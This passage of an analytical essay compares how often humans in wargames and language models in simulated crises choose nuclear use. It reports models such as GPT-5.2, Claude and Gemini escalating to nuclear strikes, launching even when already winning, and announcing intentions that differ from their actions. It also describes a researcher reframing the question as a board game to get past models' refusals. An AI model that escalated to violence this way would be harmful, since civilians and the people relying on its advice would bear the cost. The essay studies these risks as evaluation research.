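Real crises provide a partial check on the games. *Politically unthinkable* lists 13 wars and crises since 1945 with some nuclear dimension, from the Berlin blockade to the war in Ukraine, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them. If each had carried a 7.7% chance of nuclear use, the rate in Pauly's games, all 13 would have passed without it about 35% of the time. At 50%, the rate in the naval games, that would happen about once in 8,000 times. History therefore fits Pauly's rate quite well but not the naval games' rate, which is unsurprising because none of the 13 was an open war between the superpowers.

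A single crisis can still be much more dangerous than the average. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. That is four to six times the rate in Pauly's games.

| Reference class | Games with first use | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political-military games, 1958–72 | 2 in 26 | 8% | 1–25% |
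| The same games, if only one BETA game counts | 1 in 25 | 4% | 0.1–20% |
| The same games, limited to those with a live nuclear option | 2 in 21 to 2 in 14 | 10–14% | 1–43% |
| Global War Games on a superpower war, 1979–84 | 2 in 5 or 3 in 6 | 40–50% | 5–88% |

Where two counts are possible, the interval covers both. The table omits Proud Prophet because its outcome is the reason it is known. Adding it to the naval games, which it resembles most, would give 4 in 7, or 57%.

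The first three rows are the right comparison for a simulated crisis in which the players can still avoid a war. The rate of nuclear use in those rows is somewhere between 4% and 14%, before allowing for the small samples. The naval games are the right comparison for a simulation that begins with a major war or makes one hard to avoid, and nuclear use in half of such games would not be unusual.

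## Recent human games as a check on the Cold War rate

Three recent projects each ran one game many times with different players, which Cold War organisers almost never did. Rates of nuclear use in these projects ranged from zero to nearly three-quarters, a wider spread than the 8% to 50% in the Cold War samples.

### Commanders losing a war over Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, worked with MIT on a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. In *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), Cancian and Heginbotham describe 15 plays with 85 participants, all experts in fields such as military operations, Asian affairs or nuclear weapons. About a third were senior, including generals, admirals and former high officials. All but one played only once, so a few regulars could not shape the results as they may have done in the Pentagon's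 games.

Teams used nuclear strikes in 8 of the 15 plays, or 53%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 79%. The China team struck first in seven of them and the American team in one. In two more plays, the only nuclear use against an opponent was a Chinese burst high in the atmosphere, which sends out an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts electronics without directly killing anyone. The rule for first use counts such a burst as a detonation against an opponent, which brings the total to 10 of 15, or 67%.

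| How the war ended | Plays with nuclear strikes | Plays without |
|---|---|---|
| China withdrew its troops from Taiwan | 0 | 5 |
| Return to the situation before the war | 1 | 0 |
| China kept an enclave on Taiwan | 4 | 1 |
| All-out nuclear exchange | 3 | 0 |
| No settlement | 0 | 1 |

China teams usually did well at first, then lost so many ships that they could no longer supply the troops they had landed. They faced defeat in 12 plays, generally between the third and fifth weeks of the war, and in seven of those they launched nuclear strikes to rescue the invasion. In three of the seven, China won an enclave; in three, the war ended in an all-out nuclear exchange; and in one, China won only a promise that Taiwan would not become independent. The only American first strike used more than a thousand warheads. The team that launched it had been shaken by early losses and wrongly believed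 it was losing.

The combat rules produced this pattern of early Chinese success followed by failure. Cancian and Heginbotham think such a war would most likely go this way, but different rules could have led to a very different rate. In one play, the China team expected to win with conventional forces and barely raised its nuclear readiness.

The players' role also pushed the rate up. They played regional military commanders, who could only recommend nuclear use to their national leaders. The organisers told them to win "preferably without the use of nuclear weapons", but warned that failure would have national and personal consequences. The organisers also said that the leaders would deal with the political and moral questions. Control played the leaders and approved every request, but the players did not know beforehand that it would.

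The American commander in SIGMA II-64 asked for nuclear weapons without success, but Control in the CSIS game would have granted the request. The 53% therefore measures how often commanders asked for nuclear weapons, while Pauly's 8% comes from games in which teams played governments. Cancian and Heginbotham say that nobody can infer the probability of nuclear use from their results, and they think political leaders would be more likely to restrain their commanders than to push them toward nuclear use. Cancian repeats the warning against inferring a probability in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

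Game length also explains part of the gap. Each turn covered three and a half days, and the first strikes came between day 8 and day 36 of the war. If every play had stopped after three turns, one of the 15 would have had a nuclear strike, a rate of 7%. A move in a Pentagon game could cover several weeks, so three turns here cover much less of a crisis than three moves could there. But the calculation shows how much the rate depends on whether play continues until somebody is losing.

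The designers varied which targets in mainland China the American side could attack with conventional weapons, and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. This made six versions of the game, each played two or three times. In three versions, some plays had nuclear strikes and others did not, even though they began from the same position. The outcome therefore depended on the team as well as the scenario, which could not be shown from the Cold War games. Having low-yield weapons made little difference to whether China teams used nuclear weapons first. Counting pulse bursts as nuclear use, they did so in five of eight plays without low-yield weapons and four of seven with them.

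Many players refused to consider nuclear use even though the organisers had asked them to judge it by its military value. Cancian and Heginbotham take this as evidence of a broadly strong nuclear taboo. Some of these players wanted to preserve a global norm or did not want the United States to be the first to use nuclear weapons since 1945. But others feared that the war would escalate, a practical reason that would exist without any taboo.

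Other recent Taiwan exercises are less useful for estimating a rate. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (2026), for example, describes an exercise with nuclear escalation built into the scenario, three weeks into a war in 2030.

### Cabinets with a cyber weapon

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer gave their 580 players a role closer to that of the Cold War teams. The players formed 115 teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country, with a head of state and ministers. About 71% of the players were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts, and some were students.

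The game had two scenarios and took about three hours. In the first, a neighbouring nuclear power stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario. Nobody played the neighbour, and no umpire worked out what happened next.

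Schneider and her colleagues randomly varied two conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably cut the neighbour off from its nuclear forces temporarily. Some learned that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon to use against them.

| Condition | Nuclear use, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Team had a cyber weapon | 0% | 21% |
| Both sides had one | 0% | 11% |
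| Only the neighbour had one | 0% | 0% |
| Neither side had one | 0% | 0% |
| All teams | 0% | 9% |

Teams without a cyber weapon are the best match for the Cold War games, and none of them used nuclear weapons, even during an invasion. If about 50 of these teams played the second scenario, that result is compatible with a true nuclear-use rate of up to about 6%.

The overall 9% is a share of teams. If two teams faced each other and each had a 9% chance of firing first, about 17% of games would involve nuclear use. That is about twice Pauly's rate, but well inside its interval of 1% to 25%.

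Schneider and colleagues tested whether a state would fire early if it thought an enemy could disable its weapons, as is commonly feared. Many players whose own forces were vulnerable instead became more cautious, and some doubted that their nuclear weapons would work at all. Teams with a cyber weapon were bolder because they saw a chance to disarm their neighbour, although the briefing had warned them that nobody knew how long its effect would last.

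Group decisions also held some players back. One player wrote that colleagues had "overruled and impeached" them as leader for pushing nuclear use. Another team called firing nuclear weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Schneider and colleagues conclude that the taboo remains strong, but doubts about their own weapons could instead explain the vulnerable teams' restraint.

The lack of a live opponent probably lowered the rate. In the first scenario, one team authorised lower-level commanders to launch a nuclear retaliation if the neighbour successfully attacked its command system. This plan counted as restraint because there was no opponent to carry out the attack. In the same scenario, 45% of the teams that had a cyber weapon when the neighbour did not decided to use it against that kind of system. If one of those teams had played the first, a cyberattack could have set off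 a nuclear launch that neither cabinet would have ordered that day.

### Playing for points

SIGNAL, the online game that Letchford and colleagues described, left out almost all of this political setting. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 three-player games of SIGNAL in *Evidence of the unthinkable*. They recruited players partly through a laboratory at Berkeley and partly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

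Each player ran an imaginary country on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds, players competed for the highest score by building towns and bases, collecting resources and keeping territory. Two of the three players had nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In the other 216 they also had low-yield weapons, each of which destroyed one hexagon, and electromagnetic pulse weapons.

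The rate of nuclear use follows from Reddie and Goldblum's regression, which models the logarithm of the odds that a game included it. For games with only high-yield weapons, that logarithm is 0.981, so the probability is

e^0.981 / (1 + e^0.981) = 0.73

The lower-yield weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by about 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate was 73% in those games as well, so about 310 of the 425 games had nuclear use.

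Unlike Schelling and Bloomfield, the designers let players know which round was the last, when nobody could retaliate. Excluding that round lowers the rate to 63%. The final round therefore explains only a small part of the difference from the other projects, although knowing when a game will end may also change how players act in earlier rounds.

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, who advised an imaginary leader on a rival's planned military base, a cyberattack and a nuclear threat. About 33% of respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended some nuclear use, compared with 64% of those who also had lower-yield ones, a statistically significant difference.

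The survey may exaggerate the effect. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with more types of weapon had more nuclear options to choose from. Only 9% of the high-yield group and 15% of the other group ranked a nuclear option first, a difference that was not significant. The rate for the high-yield group is therefore 9% if only first choices are counted, or 33% if every action they recommended is counted.

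### Era, players or design

| Project | Who decided | Pressure on the players | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancian and Heginbotham | Experts playing military commanders | A failing invasion; leaders would handle politics and morality | 53% of plays, or 67% with pulse bursts |
| Schneider and colleagues | Mixed groups playing a cabinet | A revolt, then an invasion and a nuclear threat | 0%, then 9% of teams |
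| Reddie and Goldblum | Individuals playing online | Competition for points over five rounds | 73% of games, or 63% without the last round |

All three projects are recent, so the era cannot explain the differences between them. It also seems to explain little of the difference from the Cold War games when similar designs are compared. Cabinets facing a crisis rarely used nuclear weapons in either Pauly's Cold War games or Schneider's recent ones. Players in a major war used them in 53% of the recent Taiwan plays and 40–50% of the early naval games. These matches are rough because the samples are small and the games differ in many other ways.

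Differences between the players explain less of the variation in nuclear use than they first seem to. The Taiwan players were probably the most expert of the three groups, yet they used nuclear weapons about six times as often as Schneider's mixed teams. In SIGNAL, work experience in national security made no significant difference. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of firing first, though the evidence for this was weak. An effect of that size would reduce the share of nuclear-armed players who fired first from about 36% to 30%, far too little to explain the gap between SIGNAL and Schneider's game.

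The evidence that game design affects nuclear use is better, because Schneider and colleagues varied the design while holding other things steady. Nuclear use rose from zero to 9% in the same pool of players when the crisis became worse, and randomly assigning a cyber weapon produced a difference between 21% and zero. RAND's two contrasting games of the 1950s also suggest that design matters, though the two games had different kinds of players.

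Most of the spread among these human games therefore probably comes from their design, especially whether a player is losing a war and whether someone else will answer for the political consequences. But the Taiwan replays show that different teams can make opposite choices from the same starting position. To separate the effect of the players from that of their role, researchers would need to give officials and members of the public the same crisis, and randomly assign people within each group to play either commanders or a cabinet.

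## Language models beside the human record

Language models used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 crisis games that Payne published in February 2026. No group of human games described so far has a rate that high. But his games ran longer than the Pentagon's, and their rules rewarded escalation. GPT-5.2, one of his three models, has chosen nuclear use from under 2% to 100% of the time, depending on the test.

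In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models. All five escalated, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation had eight countries, all run by models, and began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The two simulations had different rules, so the change from "rare" to "nearly always" does not show that newer models are more warlike.

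### A crisis scored by territory

Payne's players were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The two sides were invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

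On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each option also had a number from −95 to 1,000 that was not shown to the models. The side that chose the higher-numbered option gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game.

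If Alpha launches a full conventional assault, worth 80, and Beta fires a tactical nuclear weapon, worth 450, Beta gains ground. If Alpha then pulls its forces back to where they started, worth 0, while Beta fires again, Alpha loses even more. The models were not given these numbers, but they received the result of every turn and could infer which actions gained ground. Two sides fighting at the 450 level each lost about 23% of their conventional forces per turn, but Payne describes no penalty for killing civilians. RAND's mathematicians had similar rules in the 1950s, and they also turned to nuclear weapons quickly.

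GPT-5.2's results suggest how much these rules rewarded escalation. It mostly held back in its four open-ended games against other models and lost all of them. In its eight games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six.

The scenarios also put pressure on the players. Nine games had no deadline and could last 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and several of those involved a threat to the country's survival. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the players that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. These games are more like SCYLLA III-73, whose organisers set out to explore nuclear options, than an open-ended argument about Berlin.

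### What the models chose

| Model | Sides that reached tactical nuclear use | Sides that reached all-out strategic war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 2, both after accidents |

Of the 42 sides, 32 (76%) used nuclear weapons. Both sides used them in 12 of the 21 games, and only one side did in eight games. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond stating that it was considering nuclear weapons.

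GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between conditions. It used nuclear weapons when playing one of its six sides (17%) in open-ended games and all eight of its sides (100%) in games with a deadline. In one deadline game, a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Blue in the BETA game and most of the China teams in the Taiwan plays also turned to nuclear weapons when their conventional campaigns were failing.

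The deadline alone may not explain the change, because the games with deadlines also had more threatening scenarios. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two. A known final turn removes the fear of retaliation, but leaving out the last round lowered the human rate in SIGNAL by only ten percentage points.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu in about 650 choices, and Payne calls this "somewhat alarming". The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose only 45 times. In the games people played, China withdrew its troops from Taiwan in five of the 15 plays there, but on Payne's menu this would probably count as a return to pre-crisis positions and not as a concession. The models never gave up anything they had held at the start, and under the scoring they had good reason not to.

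### What the 95% includes

The 95% is slightly too high for a comparison with human games, partly because Payne treated some threats as nuclear use. He counted any action worth 450 or more, including one that targets cities and demands surrender and another that prepares a strategic strike as a last warning. He reports three occasions when a side threatened strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so at most three of the 20 games he counted could have had threats and no detonation. If all three did, the count falls to 17 of 21, or 81%.

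The program also introduced accidents. Whenever a side took any nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. A threat against enemy forces could become a tactical strike this way. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and only the side responsible knew that its action had been unintended. A first detonation caused by an accident should not count as a player's decision, but Payne does not report how many first detonations were accidental.

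He reports that GPT-5.2 reached all-out strategic war, the top of the scale, twice. It had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents escalated both to strategic war. Gemini chose strategic war deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

Payne concludes that the models drew their main line between tactical use and total war, higher than where human strategists usually draw it. The human games make that contrast less clear. Three of the eight human plays of the Taiwan game with nuclear strikes ended in an all-out exchange, compared with two or three of the models' 20 games. The difference could be chance, since there are so few human cases, and the categories also differ. On Payne's scale, for example, a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland ranks well below strategic war, but it would count as strategic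 use in tallies like those from Pauly's sample or the naval games.

### High by which standard?

Payne writes that the models' rates of nuclear use are "remarkably high" by historical standards. He is comparing them with governments, none of which has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his own summary of the study, again compares the models with a taboo on first use that has held since then. By that standard any rate above zero is high, including the rate among the officers and officials who played the naval games of 1979 to 1981.

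He did not compare the models with people in wargames. If every game has the same chance p of nuclear use, the chance that at least 20 of 21 games will include it is:

21p^20(1 − p) + p^21

| True rate of nuclear use | Human games with about this rate | Chance of 20 or more in 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Pauly's political-military games | Practically zero |
| 50% | Early naval games | About 1 in 95,000 |
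| 67% | Taiwan plays, counting pulse bursts | 0.2% |
| 70% | None | 0.6% |
| 73% | SIGNAL | 1.2% |
| 80% | None | 6% |

Taken at face value, the models' result is very hard to reconcile with the rates in Pauly's sample or the naval games, and fairly hard to reconcile with the rate in SIGNAL. It is quite compatible with a true rate of 80%.

The calculation treats the human rates as exact, but they are uncertain. The true rate of nuclear strikes in the Taiwan plays could be as high as 79%, rather than 53%, and there would then be about a 5% chance of strikes in at least 20 of 21 games. Some threats may also have been miscounted as detonations, which matters even more for the comparison with SIGNAL. If only 17 of the models' 21 games had a real detonation, a true rate of 73% would produce at least that many 29% of the time.

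The 21 games are also not independent, because the same three players met repeatedly in the same seven scenarios. If this overlap means that the games carry only as much information as seven independent ones, then even a result of seven out of seven would occur 8% of the time at a true rate of 70%, less than 1% of the time at 50%, and practically never at Pauly's 8%.

The models clearly used nuclear weapons more often than the officials in Pauly's sample, and probably more often than people fighting a simulated war. There is no good evidence that they used them more often than the paid online players and other volunteers who competed for points in SIGNAL.

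### Allowing for length and design

Game length explains part of the gap between the models and Pauly's officials. At the officials' rate of nuclear use per move, games as long as the models' would include nuclear use about a third of the time.

Measured per turn, the models' rate of first use was at least 6%, since 20 games had one first use each and all the games together lasted 329 turns. The true rate is probably higher, because turns after the first detonation should not count. The equivalent for Pauly's games is between 1% and 3% per move. The models' rate was therefore at least two to five times as high, a much smaller difference than 95% against 8%. Pauly's figure could be as high as 9% per move, however, so there may be no difference at all.

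Comparing similar crises is more informative than comparing averages. The nine open-ended games are the closest match for Pauly's sample, because the players had time and could avoid a war. Eight of the nine had nuclear use. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 52% to almost 100%, while the upper limit for Pauly's games is 25%. Even if the three games that may have involved only threats were all among these eight, the rate would still be five in nine.

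But Claude played in seven of the nine games. Of the other two, the one between Gemini and GPT-5.2 involved nuclear use, and the one GPT-5.2 played against itself did not. A tournament with more of GPT-5.2 and less of Claude might have produced a much lower rate of nuclear use. The same problem arises with the MIT game that Walt Rostow dominated.

The models used nuclear weapons in all 12 games with deadlines. The naval games and the Taiwan plays are a better human comparison for these games because their players also faced defeat, and people used nuclear weapons in about half of them. But some of the models' prompts put more pressure on them to use nuclear weapons than the human players' instructions did. The organisers of the Taiwan game asked players to win without nuclear weapons if they could, while in the first-strike scenario Payne told the models that hesitation meant annihilation.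 Human players given that briefing might also have used nuclear weapons much more often.

Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that the taboo was always weaker than it looked and no real crisis has yet put enough pressure on it. Wargames are some of the only evidence on the second explanation, and they support it a good deal, because professionals did use nuclear weapons in games when they were losing. They don't count against the first explanation, which would still be needed to account for any difference that remains between models and people in comparable crises.

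### Single answers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, which also ran the Taiwan game, worked with the company Scale AI on *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight models on 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time.

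The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. However, Gemini also chose no escalation more often than any other model.

It would be a mistake to set this 1.9% beside the 95% and conclude that one test found peaceful models and the other found violent ones. The first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games, and a game gives the players many chances to fire. Payne's games lasted 15.7 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices in each. If each choice had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

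1 − (1 − 0.019)^31 = 45%

Payne's results show the same effect. His figures imply that only 5% to 11% of the models' choices were worth 450 or more, yet 95% of the games included at least one such choice. The comparison between the two studies is therefore roughly 2% against 5% to 11%, and Payne's figure includes some threats, which Jensen and colleagues counted separately.

The 45% is only an illustration, because choices in a game depend on each other. A player who has stayed calm for ten turns will probably stay calm on the eleventh, and one nuclear strike makes the next more likely. The benchmark also presents every crisis from the beginning, so a model never has to respond to the consequences of its last answer or to a worsening position. A rate per answer cannot be converted into a rate per game without knowing how the crisis would have developed. For the same reason, Pauly's 8% and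 the benchmark's 1.9% cannot be compared directly.

The answers also varied between runs. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Real differences in policy may explain some of this gap. Jensen and colleagues found, for example, that a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

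They consider the very low rate of nuclear use consistent with the nuclear taboo, but it is equally consistent with a judgment that nuclear weapons would not have helped, as officials said about Vietnam in SIGMA I-64.

### One model in three tests

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) built a scenario in which nuclear use was always the winning move. Two invented countries compete for a resource over ten rounds, and the model decides only the last one. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, so the other side cannot retaliate. The prompt sets winning as the model's goal and does not mention civilians or ethics. Because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game.

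GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when it was already winning easily. It was also tested in the benchmark and in Payne's games, so comparing its results shows how much the choice of test affects the same model's behavior.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to decide | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer in a crisis | At most 1.9% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another model | 17% of sides |
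| Payne, deadline | Up to 12 to 20 turns, often with survival at stake | 100% of sides |
| Touchent | The last round against an opponent that could not retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

GPT-5.2, like people, has no single rate of nuclear use. These four results are in different units, but they would disagree in any units. They vary at least as widely as the results of the recent human games, which range from none of Schneider's teams in the first scenario to 73% of games in SIGNAL.

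Small changes in wording had large effects on other models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. Telling it to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37% of runs. The five models that launched nearly every time in English, including GPT-5.2, did so in Japanese too.

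In the English runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in one of the 13 that contained moral words and in 11 of the 17 that did not. This does not prove that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model produced both together. The pattern still differs from that of Pauly's officials, who rarely mentioned ethics and nearly always held back.

### Does the escalation come from the models or the game?

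*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in which AI players faced a border crisis between two nuclear powers. At first the players could describe their moves freely and set their own aims, and the crisis stayed short of war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still found a way out of the crisis. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

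League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals in a game rather than from the models. This is a hypothesis based on anecdotal evidence, because they ran each version only a few times and did not name the model. Their game also had no menu, unlike Payne's, and they say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

Some other evidence suggests that menus matter. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. When they did, they usually proposed a mixture of the listed options or attached conditions to one. A model that would have offered a private deal has to pick something else if the deal is not on the list. In 1971, Shubik and Brewer made the same complaint about rigid games with human players.

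Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom appear in the training data.

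This is plausible, and the effect of Japanese gives it some indirect support, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells much more on the victims. But training texts cannot explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently with and without a deadline, because it had read the same texts in both cases. They could explain a general leaning towards escalation that some situations bring out and others do not. Payne suggests something similar about a later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer. He thinks this taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that gives way under enough pressure. (Panda and Reddie describe him as blaming that training for the escalation, which is nearly the opposite.)

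### Are these wargames at all?

Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie, who co-wrote the SIGNAL study, have a more basic objection. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgment, and that calling a contest between models a wargame is a "category error". Such a contest provides data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

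They are right that nobody should read Payne's 95% as a forecast of what a president would do, and Payne agrees that models would first have to be calibrated against human reasoning. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that the proper use of open-ended games with models today is to stress-test the models, and that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit.

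Despite the objection, the two rates can still be compared, whether or not the models' contest deserves the name "wargame". The comparison uses the human games as a baseline for the models and does not use the models to stand in for people. A doctor who knows the normal range can tell that a patient's temperature is high before knowing the cause. Similarly, a human rate can show that models behave differently from people in a similar crisis, even if it cannot explain why.

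The objection does weaken loose comparisons. The officials Pauly studied talked for hours, worried about their reputations and had to face their colleagues afterwards, while a model in Payne's game did none of this. The kind of player or any of these conditions could explain a difference between the two rates. Researchers can address this problem by giving people and models the same game.

### People and models in the same game

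No published study seems to have compared language models with human players on decisions about nuclear weapons. The closest is a US–China crisis game that both national-security experts and models played, but it had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Their own benchmark has no human answers, and they call for experts to answer the same questions.

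RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, comes close to comparing language models with human players. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of wars, such as one over Taiwan in 2030, and found that nuclear first use usually came when a side was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival was at stake. His tabletop exercises with people produced a similar pattern, which also fits BETA, Proud Prophet and the Taiwan plays. But Keay had given the model material that included insights from wargames, so it may partly have repeated what people had already found. He also gives no counts, so there is no rate to compare.

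A brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a 2021 study as finding that heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use. The date and finding fit John Emery's comparison of RAND's two games. If that is the study, it compares people playing under two sets of rules, so it offers no evidence about whether people and machines behave differently under the same rules.

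The newest models named in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the companies have since released newer ones. Results can differ widely even within one model family. In Touchent's English runs with neither side ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying only the menu and the goals. This would help separate the model's influence on the results from the game's, but it would still lack a human baseline. Schneider and her colleagues' cabinet game could supply one without much extra work, because the human rates are already known. Its teams wrote their plans without a live opponent, so models could receive the same briefing and answer in the same form.
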